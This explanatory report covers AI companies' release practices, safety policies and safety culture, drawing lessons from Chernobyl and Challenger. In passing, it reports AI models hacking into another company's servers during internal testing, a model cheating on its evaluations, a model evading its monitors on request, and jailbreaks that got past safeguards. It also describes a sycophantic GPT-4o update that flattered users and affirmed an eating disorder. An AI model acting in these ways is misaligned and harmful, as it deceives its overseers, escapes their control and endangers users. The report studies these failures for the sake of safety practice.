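# How AI companies' release culture and their leaders' statements about risk affect safety practice

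## How AI models are released and who speaks for the companies

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their main product is the large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on its own as an "agent". New models arrive quickly. OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta each launched one in the same week of July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. Each company has its own release culture, meaning the shared habits that determine how fast a model ships, who may delay it and what its developers must show before release. Company leaders also often speak publicly about how dangerous the technology may become.

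### The companies and their leaders

Three chief executives get most of the attention: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which makes Gemini. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) sketches all three, drawing on a book by the journalist Kevin Roose. In its account, Amodei likens himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, helped start the American bomb project and then fought to restrain the bomb's use. Altman comes across as a salesman with boundless faith in building bigger. Hassabis had expected scientists to develop AI in a well-governed laboratory and show it to the public only after solving the big problems, which is nearly the opposite of how the industry now works. These sketches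 are one journalist's summary of another's reading of motive, so they are weak evidence of what any of the three believes.

Mark Zuckerberg's Meta (the Muse models) and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (the Grok models) also build large models. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that most of the others depend on. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang in late November 2026, eleven days after Huang resigned (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). These leaders disagree about regulation. According to Nolan (2026), in *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing*, Amodei and Altman favoured common safety standards and outside evaluation in September 2026, while Zuckerberg and Huang opposed new regulation. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, wants regulation but does not want a few Silicon Valley companies to write it.

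### From a trained model to a public one

Testing starts before training ends. Engineers save copies of the model, called snapshots, during training. Some of these are "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, which let testers see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released on 1 September 2026, describes this process.

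Some of the in-house tests are automatic, with fixed tasks and a score at the end, while others need people to assess the model. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rate that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that only a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. From this and other evidence, Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind. Such conclusions determine which safeguards a model needs, and they depend on people's judgement. Anthropic held this one "with some uncertainty",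 which seems right given how far apart the raters were.

Meanwhile the company's own staff start to use the model, which is called internal deployment and carries its own risks. According to ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a group of its models, one of them still in internal testing, had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. OpenAI tightened its procedures afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers and users intend) that could block internal use of Astra, followed by a period of restricted use before most staff could use it as a coding agent. A system monitored the model's work throughout and paged people who could stop it.

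Outside testers also come in at this stage, though Anthropic ran most of its tests itself. Two that appear often are METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They sometimes find problems a company has missed. While OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, the UK institute found "universal jailbreaks" within hours. These are general-purpose tricks that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, in this case about hacking. OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public launch. According to the Center for AI Safety, METR reported that the same model cheated on its tests more than any other public model it had assessed. How much outside testers can find depends partly on the testing window, which is how long they have with a near-final model before release.

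Companies then add safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they run separate programs called classifiers that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable has the stricter ones and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones in biology and cybersecurity and is for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Strict classifiers also block some harmless work, which Anthropic accepts in Fable's case as a margin of safety.

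At Anthropic and OpenAI, executives decide whether a model is ready for release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment that rests on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board. They need approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises on whether it is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the leadership can accept or reject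 that advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Neither procedure gives an outsider a veto, and the executives who decide at both companies are also responsible for revenue.

Companies release a model with a system card, a document that reports its tests, known risks and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs past 200 pages. Cards can include unfavourable results. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than its earlier model Claude Opus 5 on an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to try. But the public first reads the card on launch day, after the company has decided to release the model, and the company may still revise the text. OpenAI amended the Astra card three times in September 2026. The changes included corrections to health-test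 scores that a misconfiguration had distorted and new caveats about how much its alignment tests could establish.

A company can give everyone full access to a model from the first day or widen access in steps, which is called staged release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, and said it hoped to offer the same abilities to all users once it had strong enough safeguards. It released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. The US government then asked Anthropic to restrict access to both models because of their hacking abilities, and the company later released them again. OpenAI also staged the release of GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it started with "trusted partners". It opened the model to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after announcing that it was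 working with officials on the model's cybersecurity risks. Staged release need not end in full access for everyone, as the lasting split between Fable and Mythos shows.

### Frontier safety policies and outside testers

Much of this procedure comes from the frontier safety policy that each company writes for itself, a published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. ("Frontier" models are the most advanced ones.) Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to METR's own work in 2023 and the first such policy to September of that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one.

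Under a typical policy, a company must have specified protections in place if a model reaches a given capability threshold. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them even during development. A company can therefore still release a model that reaches a threshold if the required protections are in place. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that same day, with stronger protections. METR found that nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development.

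These policies began as voluntary documents, and the companies that wrote them can change them. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, but in February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a substantially different one, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind, and the European Union's AI Act comes with a code of practice on the same subject. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate document for these legal duties and keeps its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In July 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken the California law by launching Grok 4.5 without a transparency report.

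Outside testers in the United States have mostly depended on whatever access the companies choose to give. Anthropic, for instance, selects the reviewers of its periodic risk reports itself, after consulting the board and with the trust's approval. The terms are fairly good, since reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism. Anthropic also rules out teams that depend entirely on the goodwill of AI companies for their revenue and reputation, effectively admitting that invited testers have a motive to be gentle. But its policy automatically requires a full outside review only when two conditions are both met: the risk report covers a model that can fully automate the work of Anthropic's AI researchers and research engineers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and the public version leaves out information that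 matters for judging the risk. The trust can also demand an outside review of any risk report, though the results may stay private.

This began to change in the summer of 2026. The government's requests about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 gave officials a role in the timing of releases, though only case by case, and Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of AI developers.

### Five kinds of public statement

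Leaders' remarks about risk fall into five kinds, and a single speech or essay may contain several of them.

On 26 January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words warning that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and may lack the maturity to use it. By September, both Amodei and Altman had gone from warning about AI to asking the industry to slow down.

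Unlike warnings, forecasts carry a date, so people can check them. In the same January essay, Amodei predicted that AI would be as capable as all humans within two years and that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would be lost within one to five years. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, checked Amodei's early 2025 forecast that AI would be writing up to 90 per cent of software code within six to nine months. That proved largely true inside Anthropic, but at most other businesses AI wrote about 20 to 40 per cent of code.

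In September 2026, Zuckerberg offered reassurance in a long post on X, arguing that the market would discipline AI companies because people will not use agents that misbehave and because harm brings legal liability. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on security and safety.

Company leaders make public commitments on their companies' behalf. That same month, Nolan reports, Altman said OpenAI would commit to having independent evaluators inside the company. They are usually called embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to models and processes.

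The last kind is the request for regulation, in which a leader asks the government for rules that bind everyone. By mid-July 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three supported independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about how large a role the US government should have.

The leaders had issued their first joint warning earlier, on 30 May 2023, in a one-sentence statement released by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were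 among them. The names listed under the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* also include Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and two co-founders of xAI, the forerunner of SpaceXAI. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

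The organisers kept the statement to one sentence to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to let the people who shared that concern see how many they were. The statement committed nobody to anything. It contained no date, no account of how extinction might come about and no step that a signatory's company would take. People disagree about whether and how such statements by leaders affect company practice, policymakers and the public. They also disagree about how the companies' release habits, which have continued alongside these statements, affect safety work inside the companies.

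## Rapid release compared with a safety culture

The habit of releasing a product early and fixing it afterwards comes from consumer software. A "beta" was once a test version released to users before the finished one. The publisher Tim O'Reilly wrote of "the perpetual beta", software that never leaves that stage. This became practical once companies ran software as an online service instead of selling it as a product, a change that O'Reilly's *What Is Web 2.0* describes. Engineers could then change a program for every user at once, or undo a change. By 2007 the photo-sharing site Flickr was releasing new versions as often as every half hour, according to Gerson's *The Perpetual Beta* (2007).

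Mark Zuckerberg made speed a principle at Facebook. *Facebook IPO* (Zuckerberg, 2012), his letter to investors before the company went public, explains the saying "Move fast and break things" by arguing that a company that never breaks anything is probably not moving fast enough. Facebook had "Done is better than perfect" painted on its walls, and its engineers would rather build a prototype than debate for days whether an idea could work. They could also test thousands of versions of the site at any given time. Facebook relied much more on trying changes and watching what happened than on showing beforehand that they were sound.

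In a rapid-release culture, people have to justify delaying a launch but not going ahead with it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares AI development with past disasters and warns of "permanent rush cultures", in which teams that fall behind schedule make up the time by reducing safety margins.

### When repair after launch is reasonable

Shipping a product first and repairing it later makes sense only when failures are visible, limited and reversible. The company then learns of them quickly, they do little harm before the repair, and the repair restores what users lost. A broken photo page meets all three conditions, because users complain within minutes, the harm is an annoyance, and an engineer can bring back the previous version.

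Even ordinary software can fail in ways that are hard to notice or that do widespread damage before engineers can fix them. Kroll and colleagues cite testimony by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, that the company ignored its own researchers' finding that Instagram's algorithms harmed teenage girls' mental health. Such harm doesn't make the software crash, and it takes research to detect. When a popular security program received a faulty update in 2024, the problem was obvious at once and engineers could fix it, but the update had already stopped many computers around the world and disrupted transport and finance.

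AI companies have their own version of the practice, called iterative deployment, in which they release successive models early, learn from real use and strengthen safeguards as problems appear. Whether the three conditions hold depends on the kind of failure. A chatbot that gives a bad recipe is much like the broken photo page, but a model that helps someone break into a hospital's network is different, because the company can't undo the break-in by withdrawing the model and may never hear of it. Ship-and-repair can therefore suit most of a model's uses but be unsuitable for a few. A rule about launches can also miss failures that happen before release. When OpenAI models hacked into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, one of them was still in internal testing.

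### Safety culture after Chernobyl

The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when an expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used it in a report on the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Haste had contributed to the accident. According to Kroll and colleagues, the Soviet leadership had pushed for faster construction of nuclear plants, and the industry had overlooked design flaws. On the night of the accident, the plant delayed a planned safety test for hours so that nearby factories could meet their end-of-quarter quotas, which left the test to a late shift that did not recognise the danger.

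The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues, as an overriding priority, get the attention they deserve. Such a culture is the set of shared habits, including reporting problems and stopping work, that give safety priority over schedule.

The expert group set concrete requirements for a safety culture. Management must declare in writing that safety overrides production and project schedules where necessary. There must be enough experienced staff to work "without undue haste or pressure", and bonuses must not depend on output alone. Large organisations must have an internal unit that scrutinises safety and reports to senior management. Managers must treat mistakes mainly as something to learn from. They may discipline people for gross negligence, but not in a way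 that encourages others to hide errors.

The group also expected every manager to reply, "But this is what we do already". It therefore looked for signs an outsider could check, such as how a manager talks to staff worried that safety work is delaying a reactor's restart. Good practices were not enough if people followed them mechanically. Kroll and colleagues cite a related caution from the sociologist Susan Silbey that engineers tend to treat culture as something an organisation can simply install, like an operating system.

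### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of the rings. As more damage turned up, NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, raised the amount they considered "acceptable", according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. In July 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches because of the problem, but the manager responsible for the boosters waived it for six flights in a row.

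On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature they had data for. A NASA official said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, which lasted about half an hour. During the break, one of them told Bob Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then reversed its advice.

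Lund later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident what had changed that evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were fit to fly, but that evening its engineers had to show that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, explained that nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail, because some of them did hold. Whichever side has to provide the proof is likely to lose when there is little data.

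The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster believing that managers had knowingly broken the rules, but she found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. Engineers had repaired the O-ring problem after each flight, the shuttle kept coming back, and the people involved came to see the risk as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which repeated small breaches of a standard come to seem normal because nothing terrible follows. In a passage that Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes, she wrote that engineers and managers together reached an understanding that let them continue "as if nothing was wrong".

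The commission put more weight on communication. The senior officials who cleared the flight did not know about the constraint or the waivers, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched had they known everything. But its own evidence partly supports Vaughan, because the project managers who did know about the erosion believed they had ample margin. Telling more people would have helped only if some of them were not yet used to the damage.

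An organisation can move slowly and document its reviews thoroughly, yet still neglect a critical safety problem. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels, starting weeks ahead. The reviews for *Challenger* produced several inches of paper, but the O-ring problem did not appear in any of it.

### Four questions for any company

Release pace alone is a poor guide to safety practice, so it also helps to ask who bears the burden of proof before launch, who can stop a release, how long the testing window is, and what happens to reports of near misses.

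In a safety culture, the people who want to launch a product have to show that it is safe enough, but rapid release shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to wait. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that this shift has happened at AI companies as it did at NASA. They rely largely on general writing about competition rather than records of particular launch decisions, so their claim is better read as a hypothesis. They do make the useful point that a staged release gradually repeats NASA's reversal if the company widens access by default and stops only when someone finds a failure. The alternative is to require positive evidence of safety before each step.

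Staff who are allowed to object may still be unable to stop a release. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, argued against the launch at length, showed the managers photographs of the damage and afterwards testified, "I had my say", but he didn't change the decision. Kroll and colleagues think the power to stop depends on whether an organisation has agreed in advance that certain concerns are decisive, so that staff don't have to win the argument again under deadline. They are also wary of official dissenters, because in experiments people assigned to play devil's advocate had limited effect when the others saw the objections as a formality. Barkett and colleagues would separate the authority to halt a release from the authority to ship it, and require written answers to safety objections. At Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, the executives who approve releases are also responsible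 for revenue.

The testing window is the easiest of the four to measure, but its length needs careful interpretation. Testers can find serious flaws quickly, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.6 within hours. But if they find nothing in a short window, that doesn't justify much confidence in the model's safety. Tests that finish after the company has committed to a release date can still improve the safeguards, but they are less likely to change the release decision.

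A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but didn't. An organisation can treat it as a warning or as reassurance that its defences held, and treating it as reassurance is how unsafe practice comes to seem normal. This can happen outside engineering too. According to Kroll and colleagues, risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test which showed that rising interest rates would reduce the value of its bonds, and the risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank. US aviation has a better arrangement, in which staff can report problems anonymously and without blame to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Barkett and colleagues want a similar system for AI.

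### Fast but able to stop

A hypothetical company releases an improved model every month, but only after a safety team outside the product side has approved it. The team has blocked launches before, even when this hurt the company, and the company investigates every near miss. It releases quickly and also has a safety culture on at least three of the four questions. Its pace may even help, because engineers can more easily trace a fault to its cause when each change is small.

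Small changes can add up to a dangerous one. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a flight-control program called MCAS that began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing gradually gave it more authority and made it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. The program then forced down the noses of two aircraft, which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Frequent small releases are safe only if someone regularly reassesses the whole product, and a new flagship model is rarely a small change anyway.

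Real companies show parts of this pattern. In May 2025 Google was releasing Gemini models quickly, yet it held back a reasoning mode called Deep Think. Google said in its *Gemini 2.5* announcement that it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" and to consult safety experts. This is some evidence that Google could slow down when it chose to, but it does not show whether anyone there could have forced a delay that the product side opposed.

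### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Two months earlier, by contrast, Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to anyone, free of charge, on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about safety testing. According to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, Gemini's head of product said on 3 April that there was no model card (Google's name for a system card) because the release was "experimental". Critics told Fortune (2025) that Google had broken promises it made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

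Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April and promised in it a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager". That August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company's models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But Google also said that it had given the institute the model only after the March release, so the institute could not have tested it before launch.

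Google has a partial defence. It promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, but the promise didn't explicitly require publication on launch day. A late model card also doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor. The "experimental" label is harder to defend because it repeats the practice of perpetual beta. If a company can release its best model to the whole public and say that it hasn't really launched yet, it can choose when to provide any evidence required before launch. For about three weeks, people outside Google had to take the model's safety on trust.

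Outsiders had even less information about xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Longterm Wiki's *AI Lab Safety Culture* lists it as a release without any safety documentation, and xAI published a system card only later. The wiki is a secondary source and gives no detail about what happened inside the company. xAI may still have run its tests, but without documents nobody outside could tell what it had checked, who had approved the launch or how long testers had. A year later, the Midas Project complained about a missing report for Grok 4.5 too, which makes it less likely that the Grok 4 gap was a single oversight.

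### Claude Mythos

Anthropic's treatment of Claude Mythos looks like the opposite of both. The company restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 until better safeguards were ready, which put the burden of proof on those in favour of release. When it launched Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, it still offered Mythos only to organisations it trusted.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak that let Fable, the public model, search for software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have prevented. On 12 June the US government barred non-US citizens from using either model. Anthropic had no way to tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored Fable on 1 July, after working with the government on a system to detect and block such jailbreak attempts.

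Here somebody outside the company had the power to stop a release, and used it within three days of launch. Anthropic responded to the near miss by building the new detection system, but it also called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave no more help with malicious activity than other public models did. That may well be true, but the comparison calls for caution, because if each company measures itself against what its rivals have already released, standards across the industry can drift without anyone noticing. Barkett and colleagues argue that this is true of new technologies in general, and that common practice becomes the standard where no mature safety standard exists.

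The restrictions did not slow development. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview in April to Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. Limiting access reduces the risk that outsiders will misuse a model and gives the company time to learn from a smaller group of users. It does much less to reduce risks that arise inside the company while staff build and use the next model.

### Assessing safety culture at AI companies

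Outsiders can seldom answer all four questions from public documents. In the nuclear industry, IAEA assessors visit plants to watch how they operate, interview and survey staff, and review records of past decisions (*Affirmative safety*, 2024). The same paper proposes that AI developers might have to present similar evidence or reach a sufficient score in an independent assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies this idea to outside auditors. It borrows a scale from safety engineering that runs from "pathological" organisations, marked by blame and denial, to "generative" ones, which look for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident. Auditors would place a company on this scale based on its practices as well as its policies.

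Reading documents takes less work, but it can mislead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75 per cent for having a strong risk culture because its framework mentions embedding "risk-aware practices" in the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers. The score measures what the company wrote, and a manager at a badly run reactor could have written the same sentence. The IAEA's experts foresaw this difficulty.

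The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, goes a little further by sending companies a questionnaire and asking a panel of experts to grade them. The survey in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) had sixteen questions on whistleblowing policies, six on outside testing before release and three on internal deployment. These come close to this report's questions about stopping power, testing windows and near misses, although the companies supply the answers themselves. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic again had the highest overall grade and OpenAI led on risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. Such large moves between editions probably reflect changes in what companies publish more than in how their staff behave, since habits tend to shift slowly.

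Barkett and colleagues concede that their argument is conceptual and that they cannot show AI companies are drifting. They chose three well-documented disasters, which can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. The evidence they cite, such as departures of safety researchers and revisions to safety policies, would also fit companies that are learning as they go. They suggest that researchers could distinguish the two by comparing every revision of the companies' safety policies with the events around it. Changes should follow new findings about safety if the companies are learning, whereas rules should loosen when a competitor pulls ahead if they are normalising deviance.

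## The argument for releasing early and learning from use

OpenAI defends its quick releases partly on safety grounds. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which it published in early 2025, gives the fullest defence of iterative deployment, the company's practice of releasing models early and learning from their use. The argument starts from a view of how AI progresses.

OpenAI now sees artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do any mental task at least as well as a person, as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, developers can best prepare for the next model by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, developers would learn little about AGI from today's models, and could practise for it only by treating weak systems as if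 they were dangerous.

The argument has four premises:

1. Real use reveals problems that tests before release miss.
2. When each model is only a little more capable than the last, each failure stays small.
3. Society adapts better to gradual change than to a sudden jump.
4. What a company learns from one model makes the next one safer.

OpenAI states most of these points explicitly. It only implies the claim about small failures, but the argument depends on that claim, because learning from a disaster comes too late for the people already harmed.

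OpenAI accepts that iterative deployment has limits. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) describes it as one of the most important things the company has figured out, but not as its only safety strategy. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. The 2025 statement also allows for models that are too risky to release openly. OpenAI might restrict such a model to trusted users, or release a tool the model had built but not the model itself.

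### GPT-2 and its disputed lesson

OpenAI's first staged release of a language model was GPT-2, in 2019. The model could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, and the company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. In February OpenAI published only a small version, about a twelfth the size of the full model. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November.

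In its 2025 statement, OpenAI treats the staged release of GPT-2 as an example of its old approach, with caution out of proportion to the model's power. Altman later called the worry "misplaced", though he credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who worked on the release, thinks the company has its own history wrong. He thinks GPT-2 did warrant caution at the time, and that releasing it in steps was entirely consistent with what OpenAI now calls iterative deployment. According to Fortune (2025), Brundage argued that the new account subtly tips OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would be the same shift in the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced on the evening before the *Challenger* launch.

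Brundage has a stake in defending his own work, but the sequence of releases supports him. GPT-2 turned out to do little harm, but nobody had that evidence in February 2019, so the outcome doesn't show that the caution was a mistake. People also lost little from the delay, because the model had few practical uses. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi worried about a company that remembers looking silly without working out exactly why its decision was wrong. Altman's principles include being cautious under uncertainty and relaxing limits as evidence comes in, which is roughly what OpenAI did with GPT-2.

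### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them.

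OpenAI explained the cause a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, the developers' system scores them on several measures, and the model becomes more likely to give high-scoring answers. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so the new score probably rewarded agreement. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes these changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

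The update then did well in automated tests of behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other people's, and those users seemed to like it. However, some of the experts who try out each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while and its written rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The company went with the good test results over the experts' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

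The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later, roughly five days after the release began.

This is good evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss, since three days of public use settled a question that weeks of preparation had left open. But the A/B test also involved real use, and its results were misleading, as was the thumbs-up data, which helped cause the flaw. Whether a company learns the right thing from its users depends on which reactions it collects, and a person's immediate approval of an answer is weak evidence that the answer was good for them. The testers' unease, which OpenAI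 knew about before launch, was better evidence than the A/B test or the thumbs-up data.

People who accept that use reveals more than tests can still argue for more caution. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes with approval a warning that no small team, however skilled, can find everything in a model that internet users will find after release. On this view, safety thresholds should include a margin, on the assumption that other people will get more out of the model than the testers did.

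The main lesson OpenAI drew from this release was also to check more before the next one. It promised to treat behaviour such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the numbers look good. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an opt-in trial phase for some releases, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

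The speed and detail of the company's explanation support the case for early release. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the company's first account thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage. If the company had tested the update internally for another month, it might have found the flaw, but other developers would probably have learned nothing from it.

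### Small changes with large effects

OpenAI didn't announce the GPT‑4o update in advance because it expected the update to be fairly subtle. It later concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them had acted on harmful advice, that would be 5,000 people, and restoring the old model would not have undone what they did. OpenAI published no estimate of the actual harm.

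Releasing in small steps does not necessarily keep failures small, because the consequences of a change depend on how many people use the model and what they use it for, as well as on the size of the change. A company could also limit the audience, for example by giving an update to 1 per cent of users and waiting a few weeks. It would then learn more slowly, because a problem that occurs once in a million conversations may not appear in a small trial. Releasing to more people reveals more of these problems but also increases the damage a failure can do.

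Steady progress in a model's abilities can also produce a sudden change in what it manages to do. Suppose a computer intrusion needs ten steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete the intrusion in about 11 per cent of attempts (0.8 to the tenth power). At 95 per cent a step, it will succeed in about 60 per cent, so a modest gain in reliability at each step turns a rare success into the usual result. OpenAI may be right that abilities progress continuously, but a company relying on that view could still misjudge the size of its next failure.

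### Society's time to adapt

The case for gradual change is strongest when the alternative is secrecy. A company that kept its models secret would go on improving them, and the public would eventually face several years of progress at once. Schools, courts and security teams would have had no chance to prepare, and outside researchers would have had nothing to study.

This supports releasing models in small steps with enough time between them. Altman wrote that the joint evolution of society and technology "requires time", but iterative deployment sets no minimum interval between releases. When several companies launch new models within the same week, the pace may be too fast for anyone to adjust, even if each step is small. The premise is plausible, but it supports a slower schedule at least as much as an early start.

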